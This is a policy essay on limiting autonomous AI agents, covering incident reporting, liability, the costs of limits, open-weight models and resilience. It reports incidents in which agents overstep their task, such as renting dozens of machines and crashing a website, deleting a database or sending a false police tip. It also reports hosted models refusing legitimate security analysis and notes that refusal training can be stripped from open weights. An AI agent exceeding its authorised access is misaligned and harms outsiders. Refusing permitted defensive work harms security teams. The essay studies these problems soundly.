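Under the last of these proposals, a developer would write a case before release for why its model doesn't threaten national security. The proposal unusually defines an incident as anything that weakens a claim in that case. If the developer had claimed that its agents never rent more machines than a task needs, the 40 machines would be evidence against that claim, and so an incident, even though the damage was small. This definition could give early warning of a flaw that might cause a much larger failure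 elsewhere. It also gives developers a reason to make as few specific claims as possible, unless the government insists on them.

Short deadlines can't make up for slow discovery, as the false police tip showed. In the Cork case, the venue knows that its site crashed, the cloud company knows who rented the machines, and the developer has a record of what the agent did. The schemes in the table put the duty to report on the developer, which may be the last of the three to hear about the damage. The American agencies recommend giving victims a way to report incidents to developers, which would probably help more than a shorter deadline.

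### Bans on fully autonomous agents

The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it doesn't ban any level of autonomy. A ban based on Mitchell and colleagues' broad definition would cover the Dublin agent, because it wrote the script that crashed the site, but it would also cover most programming tools. A ban limited to AI that develops its own objectives wouldn't cover the Dublin agent, because its user gave it the goal.

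A ban on a specific combination would be easier to apply. Lawmakers could prohibit agents from renting computers unless a person has approved each machine or a technical cap limits the total. That would have prevented most of the damage in Cork without restricting programming tools. It would do little to stop people who ignore the law and run open-weight models on their own hardware.

### Who pays?

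The law doesn't treat an agent as a person, so the venue would have to sue the events company, the developer or the cloud company. The events company is the obvious choice, because it set the task and gave the agent its account. The venue would probably have to show that the events company was careless, for example by ignoring a warning or setting no limit on the number of machines. Even then, courts in many common-law countries are reluctant to award damages for negligence when the only loss is money.

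Some governments have made claims of this kind easier. Since January 2026, California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. New EU rules treat software as a product, and people harmed by defective software won't have to prove that its maker was careless. The rules apply to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover only individuals, and only losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed data, so the venue, a business that lost bookings, couldn't use them. The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive, but withdrew it in 2025.

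Liability can change a user's decision even if victims don't recover everything. In the earlier example, approvals cost a user $5 a day and prevented $1 of harm to the user and $20 of harm to outsiders. If the user has to pay a share r of the outsiders' losses, working without approvals costs the user 1 + 20r dollars a day, so approvals become worthwhile once r exceeds 20%. The share could easily stay below that when many victims each lose a small amount, because few people will sue over $50.

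Liability gives a company no further reason to be careful once the possible damage exceeds what it can pay. The Dublin company could probably pay the venue €40,000. If its agent had instead disabled a hospital group's computers and caused €50 million in damage, the company would go bankrupt after paying a small part of it. Compulsory insurance, as for car drivers, would leave more money for the victims and give the insurer a reason to ask how many machines the agent can rent.

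## What do limits cost, and can they hold if others ignore them?

Liability and insurance give companies a reason to limit their agents, but limits cost money too, and most of that cost falls on people whose agents would never have hurt anyone. Critics of tight limits also argue that criminals will ignore the limits and that defenders need capable agents as much as attackers do.

### Slower agents that do less

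An approval prompt can delay an agent for far longer than the few seconds a person spends answering it. Suppose an agent needs 20 approvals in an afternoon, and its user, busy with something else, takes ten minutes on average to notice each one and 20 seconds to answer it. The user spends about seven minutes answering prompts, but the agent sits idle for more than three hours.

Limits also make agents less useful. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM who had all worked on reducing an agent's risks. Each developer chose one risk and mapped its causes, its consequences and the team's controls. Many of the controls worked by making the product less like an agent.

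| What the developers restricted | Number who did so | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | 15 | The agent follows a fixed workflow instead of choosing its own steps |
| Environment | 8 | The agent gets a few tools with narrow purposes |
| Autonomy | 7 | The user must confirm before the agent deletes a policy |
| Goals | 5 | The agent gets easier problems |

Twenty-two of the developers said that controls added engineering work, and 12 described a trade-off with the agent's performance. "The more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is," one said. Six mentioned the cost of extra computation. Seventeen worried that the controls were themselves inconsistent, often because they also relied on language models, so the controls need checking too.

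These numbers count what came up in hour-long interviews at one company, so the other 28 developers may also have required their agents to get approval. The study didn't measure how much the limits reduced performance. Some limits improved the product. Narrower problems raised the success rate, and a check partway through a long task saved users from waiting an hour to find out that the agent had misunderstood them.

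The developers mostly ranked risks by the threat to their own product, such as unreliable results or lost customers. By that measure, a limit that protects someone else's website looks like a burden with no benefit. Nine developers had put off safety work because of time pressure and ten because of other business priorities, so a company that does this work may well be competing with others that don't.

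### The cost of not deploying

Anthropic argues that holding agents back means forgoing more benefits as they improve. Refusing to deploy an agent that can do the work of a whole team sacrifices far more than refusing one that can only tidy a spreadsheet. At some point, it argues, the benefits heavily outweigh the risks, provided that developers can make the product safe.

The argument works if an agent's value grows at least as fast as the expected harm. Suppose an agent does $2,000 of useful work a day and causes $500 of expected harm. If a better model with wider access raises both figures tenfold, the net benefit rises from $1,500 to $15,000 a day. But if the value of the work grows tenfold and the expected harm grows fiftyfold, the owner loses $5,000 a day on average.

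There is little evidence on how much limiting agents reduces productivity. Anthropic says its developers are more productive now that its agents have wide access to internal systems, but gives no figure. OpenAI's completion rates for delegated tasks don't measure time saved, because a person may spend as long checking a task as doing it. A better test would be to give similar teams the same agent, require approvals in only some teams, and compare how much of their work is still in use a month later.

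Most companies can use a limited agent instead of going without one, so they lose only the work that the limited agent can't do. Some limits also let people give an agent more freedom. For example, Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can run inside it without anyone approving each action.

### Should websites have to let agents in?

Many websites block agents altogether, which limits what people can use them for. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* that anyone entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. The right belongs to the user, and the agent is closer to a browser or a screen reader, so a website that blocks the agent is blocking the user. A company may have a good reason to stop customers from lending their accounts to friends, who might otherwise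 have paid for their own. That reason doesn't apply to an agent, which was never going to become a customer.

Agents could compare contracts, challenge unfair charges and give ordinary people the kind of help that the wealthy get from lawyers and brokers. But a platform with complete control over access could block these agents to make it harder for users to leave, or admit only its own agent.

Pattison and colleagues would therefore require platforms to disclose how they treat agents, justify each restriction by a concrete harm, and use the least restrictive measure that works. Platforms could restrict agents to limit server load, prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or, in exceptional cases, reserve a support group for humans, but not to protect a market position. Safety tests that reveal a credible danger would count as evidence, so a platform could act before an accident happened.

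The proposal would itself limit agents. An agent would have to identify itself, prove that a user had authorised it and stay within the task the user delegated. Pattison and colleagues use these limits to answer Mitchell and colleagues' case against fully autonomous agents. They want authorised agents to have access, but they aren't defending unlimited autonomy.

That answer assumes that agents stay within their task, which the incidents of 2026 give good reason to doubt. Identifying agents doesn't solve the problem, because a hijacked agent still presents its user's valid credentials. A person's right to visit a page also never needed a speed limit, but platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may generate 20 times as much traffic as a human user.

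The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Supporters of tight limits would keep an agent out until its developer had shown that it was safe, whereas Pattison and colleagues would let it in unless the website could show a danger. Their default seems right for reading pages at roughly human speed, but it is much harder to defend for payments, contracts and public submissions, where a small website may not discover the danger until it has been harmed. Even under Pattison and colleagues' principles, Wikipedia was entitled to ban TomWikiAssist, an agent that began editing and writing articles in March 2026, because many such agents could overwhelm its volunteer reviewers.

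### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are the main reason to doubt that limits will hold. Once a developer releases the weights, it can no longer monitor users, fix weak safeguards or withdraw the model, as AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has some effect, but people who have the weights can often undo that training easily.

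The best open-weight models are only months behind closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the first day on which a publicly available closed model matched an open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so measuring it on a release date makes it look smaller than it usually is.

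The gap in hacking ability seems to be somewhat larger. In July, AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was four months behind closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months, using a newer model and different tests.

These estimates depend on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare for public questions. The estimates also leave out stronger models that companies haven't released. Even so, a criminal who can't get a leading closed model to cooperate may be able to use an open-weight model of similar ability within a year.

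That model may refuse few harmful requests. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Price is hardly a barrier either. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far.

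### Limits that don't need the criminal's cooperation

Whether a limit still works when a model's weights are open depends mostly on who controls the limit. A criminal can remove any limit on their own computer, but has no control over a cloud company's quotas or a bank's checks.

| Limit | Who controls it | Does it stop a criminal with an open-weight model? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The developer, until it releases the weights | No, the criminal can train them away |
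| Monitoring, bans and a stop switch for the model | The developer | No, the requests never reach the developer |
| Approval prompts, sandboxes and spending caps | Whoever runs the agent | No, the criminal leaves them out |
| Machine quotas and account closures | The cloud company | Yes on rented machines, but not on the criminal's own or hijacked ones |
| Logins, request limits and security fixes | The website | Yes, as far as they work against any attacker |
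| Payment checks and frozen accounts | Banks and payment companies | Yes, unless the criminal can use cryptocurrency or doesn't need to pay |

The third row contains most of the limits that a business would put on its own agent. These limits are worth keeping even if criminals ignore them, because they help prevent accidental harm. The deleted Replit database and the false police tip both came from agents whose owners meant no harm, and owners like these have good reason to use a sandbox or a cap. The same limits work on an open-weight model if an honest owner applies them.

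Limits applied by cloud providers, websites and payment companies also have drawbacks. Identity checks slow down students renting their first machine as well as criminals, and attackers move to whichever company checks least. These limits are best at making attacks more expensive and less frequent, but they can't guarantee that no rogue agent finds a computer to run on.

A developer's own restrictions can still give defenders time. If open-weight models match today's best hacking model in six months, defenders who already have access to that model have six months to find and fix the flaws it would exploit. The restriction achieves much less if they don't use that time.

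### Defenders need agents too

The attack on Hugging Face showed that limits on AI models can hinder defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. They started with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2 on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would normally take days.

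This is strong evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but weak evidence against limiting what agents can reach. The safeguards blocked requests based on their content, which looked the same whether an attacker or an investigator sent them. The agents were reading logs, which doesn't require access to the open internet. Running the model in-house also gave Hugging Face tighter control, since the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. Hugging Face says the experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advises having a capable model tested and ready before an attack. Hosted providers could also verify security teams in advance and keep their safeguards for everyone else.

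Agents that repair flaws need more access than agents that read logs, and waiting for approval can be dangerous. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, because the fixes were already public and revealed where the flaws were. The model did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. A person who takes a week to approve an urgent update may therefore give attackers a week to exploit the flaws it fixes.

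The repair agent still doesn't need unlimited access. It can write and test a fix on a copy of the system, and its owner can decide in advance which emergency steps it may take alone. Cancelling a stolen password is a good candidate because the owner can easily issue a new one, but installing untested software on every computer in a hospital is not.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University would put most of the effort into preparing society for attacks and accidents. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, their main answer to catastrophic risk was resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They developed the argument in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, also published by the institute.

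Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and inspections, and it works as well as it does because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and open-weight models follow the leading ones within months. A government that wanted to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to restrict open weights, then license new models, and perhaps control what researchers may publish. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat the effort. Defences such as better software updates, rewards for reporting flaws, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA help no matter which model an attacker uses.

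They also warn about the power such restrictions would give governments. The United States once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some, but encryption later became the basis of online banking. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* similarly warns that officials could now use model reviews and export controls to punish companies that displease them.

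The journalist Derek Thompson takes the opposite view in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson thinks that AI is abnormal because new dangers can emerge that even its developers didn't foresee, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling a product. Resilience does work less well against such dangers, since it is hard to prepare for an attack nobody has imagined.

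Speed is another difficulty. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede much of this. They expect a rough transition, accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) favour a broad mix of defences and call resilience the most neglected part.

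Their argument is strongest against rules on which models companies may release. It is much weaker against limits on what a particular agent can access, and *AI as Normal Technology* itself includes least privilege and circuit breakers among the ways to control AI. A hospital that gives its agent read-only access becomes more resilient. The case for restricting access in advance is best where recovery is impossible. A backup can restore patient records that an agent deleted, but nothing can make leaked records private again.

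### When is a limit worth its cost?

A limit is worth having if the harm it prevents, including harm to outsiders, is greater than the delay, lost work and checking it causes. The chance of a rare accident is hard to estimate, so it can be easier to ask how much the limit would have to reduce that chance to pay for itself:

**reduction needed in the yearly chance = yearly cost of the limit ÷ loss from the accident**

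One example is the agent in Dublin that crashed a venue's website, costing the venue €40,000. The costs below are invented, with an hour of work valued at €30.

| Limit | Yearly cost | Reduction needed in the yearly chance of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before renting more than two machines (four requests a year, €10 of delay each) | €40 | 0.1 percentage points |
| Never rent machines (staff spend 100 hours watching for cancellations) | €3,000 | 7.5 percentage points |
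| Ask before opening any page (500 pages a day, five seconds each, 240 days a year) | €5,000 | 12.5 percentage points |

The first limit is easy to justify, since it pays for itself if it prevents one crash in a thousand years. The third is the most expensive and would barely reduce the risk, because the scripts on the rented machines loaded the booking page without anyone's approval. But for an agent that could do €50 million of damage to a hospital group, even a limit costing €5,000 would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of that damage by one in 10,000.

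Whether a limit is worthwhile for the events company depends on whether it has to pay for the venue's loss, so the decision can't always be left to the agent's owner. The limit's value also depends on whether it binds whoever would cause the harm. A sandbox on the company's own agent doesn't restrain a criminal's agent, so its benefit has to come from preventing the company's own accidents. A hosted model's refusal to help with hacking does hinder criminals, but that benefit shrinks as open-weight models catch up, while the refusals continue to hinder honest security teams.

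If two limits prevent the same harm, the one that leaves the agent more useful is better, as long as it still allows urgent repairs. The owner should compare the limits again whenever the model or its access changes.
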